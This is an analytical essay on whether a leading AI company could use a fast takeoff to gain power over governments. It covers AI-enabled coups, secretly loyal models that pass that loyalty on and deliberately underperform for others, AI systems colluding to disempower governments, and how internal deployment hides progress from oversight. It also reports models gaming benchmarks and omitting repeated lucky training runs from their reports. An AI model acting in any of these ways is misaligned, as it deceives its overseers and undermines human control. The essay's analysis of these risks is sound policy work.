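The leading companies are much closer to one another. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind, level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Eight days later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top.

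If the public scores are a good guide, the one-week lead is strong evidence against a single winner. At ten times today's speed, a week would bring only about ten weeks of today's progress. Anthropic and OpenAI would go through an intelligence explosion almost together, and both could be far ahead of everyone else. Leads have sometimes lasted longer, though. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 set the record for time at the top of the index.

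But public scores cover only released models. Companies use their newest models internally first, and release dates depend on safety tests, prices and what competitors are doing. Two models released in the same week may have been ready months apart. A company whose AI had become very good at AI research would also have a reason to keep it for its own researchers. The gap between companies' internal models, which matters most for a takeoff, could therefore be much larger than the public one, or the leader could be a different company.

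General scores may also fail to show differences in research ability. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A small improvement in overall score could matter a great deal if it came with the ability to run a whole research project without help.

### How much AI research AI already does

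According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026.

AI may do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be greater, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Anthropic made the 26 per cent estimate itself, using ratings from its own models.

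OpenAI reports similar progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an AI that carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. But Anthropic said in June that no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent something new. They chose a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. The models had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access, and each had to find a method of its own that beat a strong existing one.

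GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement, or 35 per cent on a generous reading, and Claude Fable 5's method achieved none. Sol's method also made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's report left them out.

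Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still didn't match its results. So AI has trouble both coming up with ideas and making known ones work, and people have to check its claims. However, this was a single task with a limited budget, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI does better when success is easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition program to 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 did best of the three models tested, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evidence of rapid progress comes from narrow tasks like this one, where a computer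 can check the answer.

The difference between the two kinds of task helps reconcile Anthropic's 26 per cent with Epoch AI's 15 per cent. Much of a company's research consists of writing code, fixing errors and running experiments that someone has already designed. AI can take over much of this work before it can choose a promising question or recognise a disappointing result. But the calculation that leads to a tenfold acceleration applies only once AI does all of the research.

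That point may not be far away. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI will be able to complete research projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that AI's research abilities were also getting harder to measure. Ord adds that even an unlimited score for task length would mean only that AI never failed at the kinds of task tested. It might still lack the creativity to invent a better way of building AI.

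## Whether a lead in AI could become power over governments

A company with by far the most advanced AI would still have to turn that lead into money, weapons or influence before it could disregard a government. Christiano estimates that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, which gives a rough idea of how much money that would take.

### Christiano's sum with a present-day budget

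According to its securities filing, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. It spent slightly more than it earned, so its revenue is a fair estimate of its budget. To do the $10 trillion of work a year that Christiano had in mind, Anthropic would have to become about 150 times as productive. The world economy has grown by about half since 2014, so a similar share of it would now be about $15 trillion, and Anthropic would have to become about 220 times as productive.

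A gain of that size is harder to get than the calculation suggests, because it would have to apply to everything the company buys as well as its staff's work. Anthropic spends much of its money on computing. Better AI could get more work out of each chip, but it couldn't quickly make a chip factory or a power station deliver 200 times as much.

A project that only had to defeat armies would need a smaller gain. The US government spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, so Anthropic could match that spending with a gain of only about 15 times. Matching the spending wouldn't give it an army, though, because the Pentagon also has ships, aircraft and warheads accumulated over decades, and could use them long before a company could build anything similar.

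Christiano expected governments to confiscate a very rich firm's assets. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because the world was completely unprepared, but he would have been surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible.

One of Grace's readers imagined a hedge fund that secretly develops an AI with superhuman ability at trading and hacking. Its competitors notice the profits immediately, and investigators uncover the scheme before the AI has learned much about influencing politicians or resisting shutdown. Any company that became rich before it could influence or resist a government would have the same problem.

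Another reader suggested a less conspicuous approach, modelled on the Italian mafia. The mafia ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and kept the rest from working together. An AI company might likewise gain power through a government's own institutions without defeating them.

### How a government could come to depend on one company

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) described two ways the leading company could gain power over its own government. The first begins with self-defence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, software developers already need AI to find security flaws before someone else's AI does. Auditors may soon need it to detect fraud, and police to stop drones. Eventually every army would depend on AI to protect it from other countries' AI.

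If several companies sold equally good AI, a government could switch between them. But in a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months might make every other system useless against the leader's. In Cotra's example, people might then have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the leading AI were loyal to its company or the chief executive, a government using it would in effect be employing foreign double agents.

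The second way is for the company to keep its best AI to itself. Cotra thought it plausible that a company with exclusive use of a vast superintelligent workforce could rapidly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

A company taking the second route wouldn't need customers. But it would lose the income from selling its best AI, and it would have to obtain materials, build weapons and test them in a country whose police could visit at any time. The first route is slower and easier to miss, because each contract would look like an ordinary purchase. But it requires officials to keep buying from one supplier after they have reason to worry about that supplier.

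An army's dependence on a company's AI gives the company bargaining power over the government, but not control of it. If the company threatened to switch off the AI, the government could seize its offices, its data centres and the model's weights. The threat would work only if the AI refused to serve its new owners, or if the government couldn't survive the interruption. Even a company that never threatened anyone would be hard to fine, break up or shut down if the army couldn't function without it.

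One of Cotra's readers thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than either route. Cotra also described a case in which the company doesn't end up in power. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese armies both had goals of their own, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

### Taking power without human followers

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, and in established democracies most soldiers expect one another to refuse an order to overthrow the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could remove this protection.

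The first risk is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. If an army replaces soldiers with robots that put the head of state's orders above the law, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Forethought doesn't expect armies to choose such a design in normal times. But a president is usually the formal head of the armed forces and can reasonably argue that the robots should obey presidential orders. In a war or a crisis, the army might deploy the robots before anyone has decided what they should do when an order conflicts with the law.

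AI that appears to serve the army or a ministry could also be secretly loyal to plotters, and staff would then cooperate with them without knowing it. Forethought thinks senior executives of a leading AI project are best placed to arrange this. At present many technical staff would have to help, and the deceptive AI that researchers have built so far is easy to detect. If AI took over AI research, an executive might not need human helpers, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next. Detection methods will improve too, but inspectors might be using weaker AI than the company they were inspecting.

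The third risk is that a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. Today anyone developing a new weapon needs engineers, and engineers can resign or tell a journalist. A small group with millions of AI experts could do the work without human engineers. Companies will probably restrict even their own staff's access to the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive might be able to insist on an exception.

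These risks make one another worse. An executive with a research AI that obeys no one else could use it to put a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model could then deliberately do worse work for everyone else, so that only the executive had access to its full abilities.

Open loyalty mostly helps presidents and generals, because they command the institutions that would use the AI. A company that wanted to defy its government would have to rely on hidden loyalty or exclusive access. Nationalizing the company wouldn't necessarily remove the risk. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a US government project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, gives later systems a hidden loyalty, and uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

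Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter might therefore need to control only a small part of an automated army. But this precedent applies less where most soldiers are still human and loyal, because they could intervene.

Takeoff speed affects this risk in two opposite ways. A fast takeoff gives the first project the largest lead in capability, but it might be over before any army had replaced many of its soldiers with robots. The project would then have few military robots to control and would have to build its own or persuade people to fight for it. In a slow takeoff, armies would have time to automate, but the project would have more rivals and inspectors would have better tools. A coup by a company looks most likely if armies automate first and one company then suddenly pulls ahead.

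### Persuading people instead of replacing them

If a company tried to win over the government by lobbying, as Kokotajlo expected, its success would depend on how persuasive its AI was. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of skilled people in 18,978 conversations.

In the first of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human team was a group of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

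The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage disappeared. Normally it began each reply almost instantly and wrote 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from giving people more information, not from an unusual power over their minds.

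The effect extended to behaviour. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

These participants knew they were discussing a particular proposal. A company trying to influence a whole country might prefer that people not notice the persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their users' opinions of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever they could raise the subject without arousing suspicion.

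The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation, which some of the other participants had at the end, moved opinions by 0.36. With a typical spread of opinion, the campaign would move a person in the middle past about 1 per cent of the population, and the conversation would move them past about 14 per cent.

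Velez and his co-authors conclude that an AI company would have to argue openly to have much effect, which would make it easier to regulate and more likely to lose customers. If hundreds of millions of people used the chatbot, even a tiny shift could decide a very close election. But the researchers chose basic income partly because few people feel strongly about it, so a hidden campaign for a party or president might have even less effect.

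There is also little sign of such influence outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, but found no evidence that it works in the real world as it does in studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks it may be harder to turn persuasive ability into real influence.

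Instead of persuading the public, a company might need to persuade only a few officials who ask its AI for advice every day. These officials would be having open conversations with the AI, which is the kind that works, and might have many of them. But they would also hear from colleagues, rival companies and foreign governments, some with persuasive AI of their own. As Hackenburg and colleagues warn, such contests could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI, so a company that kept its best model to itself would have an advantage.

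### What a technological lead is worth in war

A project that gained control of its own government, or belonged to it from the start, would still have to deal with other countries. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that such a project could defeat them. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly the same number of troops and tanks, or fewer, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

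The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had fairly ordinary advantages: guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Aschenbrenner concluded that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a century of technological progress in a decade. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at today's rate, similar to the lead in the Gulf War. For a four-month lead to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance 60 times as fast as it does now.

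Military technology would probably speed up less than AI research, because engineers have to test a new aircraft, factories have to build it and pilots have to learn to fly it. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had completed these steps before the war, so its lead was in equipment it could use rather than in designs.

Aschenbrenner thought robots could also solve the problem of production by building more robots and factories, and that the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. If two countries started with equal economies, and one grew at 30 per cent a year while the other grew at 3 per cent, the first economy would be about ten times as large as the second after a decade, but only about a quarter larger after one year. Rapid industrial growth could therefore win a long contest, but it would do little for a project only a few months ahead.

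Aschenbrenner thought that if a lead of months did prove decisive, it might be because the side ahead could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking or threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones. Hacking would need no new factories. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) is more doubtful in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He accepts that advanced AI would probably be militarily useful to the country that develops it, but thinks the benefits of being first are uncertain and easy to overstate.

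The Gulf War also shows that winning a battle is different from ruling a country. The coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years. When American troops removed him in 2003, their technology didn't prevent years of insurgency. An AI-controlled police force might make occupation easier, but it would require far more equipment than a 100-hour ground war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

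### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter an attack

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, millions of tiny drones might disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

The political scientist James Fearon disagreed in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with the research organisation RAND. He thinks nuclear weapons changed international politics mainly because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so winning battles doesn't protect the enemy's cities. He thinks many people misunderstand this.

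North Korea is his example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that without a powerful ally would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Now it can deter an invasion on its own. On this view, even a huge economic advantage from AI wouldn't let its owner conquer a nuclear state.

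To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need a surprise attack that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, or an almost perfect defence against them. The attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores and destroy them at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal. If each of 1,000 independent steps had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of them all working would be only 37 per cent. An AI could include backups, but it would still have trouble estimating the whole plan's chance of success.

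The opponent would also respond, perhaps by building decoys, moving its weapons more often and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Better missile defences would encourage it to find other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. A cyberattack might disable communications, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

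Fearon acknowledged that he had no answer if AI could control people's minds, though he thought nuclear weapons might then be a minor problem. The persuasion experiments show nothing close to mind control. He also objected to arguments that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against every imaginable threat.

Fearon's argument is weakest on timing, because a country might need years to build better submarines or new warning systems, and a fast takeoff wouldn't leave it that long. But the attacker would face delays too. Fearon stresses the gap between having an idea for a weapon and having one that works in the field. If takeoff lasted a few weeks, both sides would still have the weapons they started with, including submarines already at sea. Deterrence would be in more danger if the leader had a few years to build new sensors and drones and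 its opponent didn't notice or couldn't afford to respond.

Nuclear weapons are much less useful to a government when the threat comes from one of its own companies. The United States couldn't credibly threaten to bomb California to stop a laboratory there. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that AI able to defeat a foreign superpower would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to contain. A small group might therefore find it easier to take over its own country, including its nuclear weapons, than to conquer another nuclear power.

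### Sabotage by rival states

Other countries might act against a leading AI project before they knew whether it could disable their nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state that aggressively tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

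They describe increasingly serious responses, in which rivals would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with its training. If that failed, rivals could openly attack its computers or power supply, bomb its data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A project could put its data centres underground, but building them would take three to five times as long, and its own staff could still betray it.

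Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish between two kinds of advantage a country could gain from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its opponents in most ways, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome that deterrent too, and its rivals' survival would depend on its goodwill. They believe rivals would act to prevent a monopoly because the project would endanger them whether it kept or lost control of its AI.

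The historical evidence for their theory is mixed. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's equipment for enriching uranium. The United States and China can now both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran could not do.

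*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Either side would rarely know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

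This argument is stronger against bombing than against quieter methods. A rival might only need to delay one training run or steal one model, and it could do either without admitting responsibility. Theft might be the better choice, because it would help the rival as well as reduce the leader's advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the dispute and notes that some analysts expect spying to make any advantage short-lived.

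Rendall and his co-authors are more worried about what frightened states might do. An AI's strength is harder to measure than the number of missiles and aircraft, which satellites can count, so two governments could go to war because each believed it would win. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will remain safe from a first strike, a government that believed otherwise might attack early in a crisis.

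Faster technology would leave less time to correct such mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

The danger of sabotage gives a private company a reason to rely on its government. A company can hire guards and security engineers, but it can't shoot down missiles or threaten to retaliate against China. If foreign spies and saboteurs were trying to stop it, the company would probably ask the state for protection, which would give officials a strong reason to find out what it was building.

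### The first atomic bombs and the Spanish conquests

People often compare a lead in AI to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, although the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions how useful the comparison is. One of Grace's readers doubted that bombing Soviet cities would have let the United States dominate the world, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. American bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

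Being the only country with nuclear weapons didn't let the United States make the Soviet Union obey it. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and a year later the Soviet Union tested its own first bomb, with the help of information from spies.

Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligent AI could help with every later invention, including better weapons, so its owner might keep pulling ahead. But the US Army Air Forces already had planes that could carry the first bombs, while a company with a superintelligent AI would have to find a way to use it against an army. The American nuclear monopoly also belonged to a government throughout, so it is weak evidence about whether a private group could defy one.

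The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires look more like the work of a small group, since Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each began with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

Readers in Grace's group disagreed about how much of the Spaniards' success was due to superior technology. The Spaniards took rulers hostage, their diseases killed people who had no immunity, and many local people who hated the ruling empires joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between groups of people, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge.

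He has a good answer on allies, but the comparison fails in other ways. The Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans and couldn't copy their weapons in time. A leading AI company's rivals read its research, use its released models and hire its former staff. The Spaniards' home was also across an ocean, where their enemies couldn't reach their ships, workshops or families. An AI company's own government can reach its computers and employees.

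The conquerors' relations with Spain are more relevant to a company that hopes to act without government. Cortés sailed in 1519 against the orders of the governor of Cuba, conquered the Aztecs, and asked the king to approve what he had done. The king made him governor but later replaced him, and from 1535 a viceroy ruled Mexico. In Peru, Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled against the Crown, and royal forces captured and executed him in 1548. The conquerors' horses and steel gave them no advantage over a government that also had them. An AI company would be in a stronger position only if it had much better AI than its own government could obtain.

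## Whether a government would know in time and could intervene

A government can copy, seize or shut down a company's best AI only if officials know it exists. They may not find out on their own, because developers use their newest models internally before outsiders can try them.

### How internal use hides progress

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats it as a separate stage between research in a closed test environment and release to the public.

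Companies have ordinary reasons to delay releasing a new model, since they want to find faults before customers do and safety tests take time. But the model first helps with AI research during this delay, so a company could automate much of that research without anyone outside noticing, as Chan and colleagues warn. It could use one unreleased model to build the next, and go through several generations before releasing anything.

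OpenAI described an example in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Its staff had been using a model that could work for long periods on difficult problems. It failed in ways that the company's tests hadn't revealed, so OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. The public learned about the failures from OpenAI's own account. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI to assess such risks before broad internal use rather than after it.

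In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) guessed, without giving data, that a leading capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

Secrecy would also become easier as AI took over the research. Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, both became public after employees objected. A company whose AI did most of the research could share the secret with far fewer people. Kokotajlo thought only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the latest systems could do.

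A delay of three to nine months would matter much more during a takeoff than it does now. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months, each time faster than the last. About four doublings happen in the last three months and about seven in the last nine months. At the end of that period, an official with nine-month-old information would know about only the first two doublings, and the company's software would be more than 100 times better than the official thought.

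Kokotajlo accepted that secrecy might fail if an AI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. A company might also reveal its project by moving chips from serving customers to running its own AI researchers. Customers would notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but they wouldn't know why.

### What companies have to report

Few laws require a company to tell a government how much of its research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues found that existing rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. They cited laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

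California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by TensorFeed. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model before they deploy it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

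A summary of risks doesn't measure the speed of research, though. A company could honestly report a low risk of catastrophe while AI did nearly all its research, and a fast takeoff could begin and end between two summaries. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but rapid progress that goes according to plan isn't a safety incident.

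The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. Developers that sign the code of practice agree to send the European Commission a report on each of their most powerful models when they release it. It is less clear what they have to tell the Commission about a model they use only internally.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, shows how one developer interprets them. It applies to released models and covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that an AI will get around human oversight. That risk doesn't seem to include executives using an obedient AI to gain power.

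In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act requiring companies to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that developers can choose whether to take part. By August the government still hadn't published the details, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

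The review may be stricter than it looks. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking the government's approval in July to release its most powerful model. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and described the arrangement as "like a secret regulatory regime".

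If he is right, some officials know much more than the law entitles them to. But a company asks for approval when it wants to release a model, so it would have no reason to ask if it wanted to keep the model for its own research.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require standard reports on what share of research AI does, how fast software is improving, and how a company decides to use a new model more widely. They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations. OpenAI began a similar voluntary pilot in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from within. OpenAI could end the pilot just when an outsider's view mattered most.

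### The laws a government could use

Once officials knew about a dangerous project, they would have to find a law that let them act quickly.

The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and decide where scarce materials go. The president could use it to claim a company's computing power for the army, or to send new chips to a different project. It is much less clear that the president could use it to stop research or take over a company.

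In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, without relying on that Act. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. The owners got their mills back, and the delay hadn't changed what the mills could do. But eight weeks could be most of a fast takeoff. A president who illegally seized an AI company might have superintelligence before a final ruling, and so might a company that won a temporary court order against a lawful seizure.

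Secrecy orders are a weaker tool. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from publishing a patent application that might harm national security. In 1978 the NSA obtained such an order against a Wisconsin computer scientist's encryption device, then dropped it after protests. The government could not use one against an AI company that never applied for a patent. Even if the company did apply, the order would mainly keep the invention from the public and rivals, which is what a company hoping to extend its lead would want.

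The US government can act fastest through export controls, as it showed on 12 June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

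Anthropic complained that the government hadn't explained its security concerns. It said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A single letter had kept the company's best products off the market for 18 days.

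The order restricted access to two finished models but didn't tell Anthropic to stop training new ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The same power could also extend to staff, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and many AI researchers there are foreign nationals. An order covering staff would immediately remove some of a laboratory's best people, though this would do less damage once AI had taken over their work.

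### Chips, electricity and people

A project that ignored these laws would still need hardware that a government can restrict. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States has already used its influence over both companies to restrict China's supply, and it could restrict a domestic company's supply far more easily.

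Cutting off the supply of new chips would slow a project that needed more of them. It wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, because the project could use the chips it already had. To stop that kind of explosion, officials would have to turn off the data centres.

The largest AI data centres use about as much electricity as a big nuclear reactor produces. A grid operator could disconnect such a data centre, although backup generators might keep part of it running, and some sites have their own gas turbines. The government might not need the AI company's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so officials could order those companies to shut it down. Chan and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research without shutting down everything else.

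Without such preparation, a shutdown would be disruptive, because the same data centers may run customer service, medical software and the government's own AI. Officials would also have to find every site where the company kept its model. If they missed one, or if the company had already copied the weights abroad, the research could continue.

A government can act against people more easily than against data centres, but doing so gives it less control over a project as AI takes over the research. A court can jail an executive for contempt, and police can stop engineers from entering a building. Engineers can also delay a project that needs them by refusing to work. If AI has replaced all but a handful of them, arresting those who remain might not slow the research, and could remove the only people who know how to stop the AI safely.

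All these measures depend on the AI still being unable to resist. If it could defend its data centre with hacking or drones, the government might have to use a bomb to cut the power.

### A company decides who gets a capability

Before the government's order in June, Anthropic had already tightly limited access to Mythos because it considered the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks too dangerous for general release. It sold the public a restricted version, Fable. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos.

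OpenAI announced a similar plan in September 2026. The company said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

There is a good argument for giving defenders early access to a model that finds security flaws, because they can repair their software before criminals attack it. But this also means that a private company chooses which banks, hospitals and governments get protection early. Any that it refuses might be left open to attack by anyone with a similar model.

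This is the closest example in 2026 of a company acting without government in the modest sense. Anthropic needed no new law to withhold a powerful capability or choose who received it. But it couldn't defy the government, and it obeyed within hours when the Commerce Department objected to its choices.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

The longest dispute of the year began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work.

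The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

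The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This resembles Cotra's worry that a government relying on a company's AI would be employing the company's agents. Anthropic had asked only for limits on two uses, but a company that can build a limit on surveillance into its models could in principle also build in something harmful.

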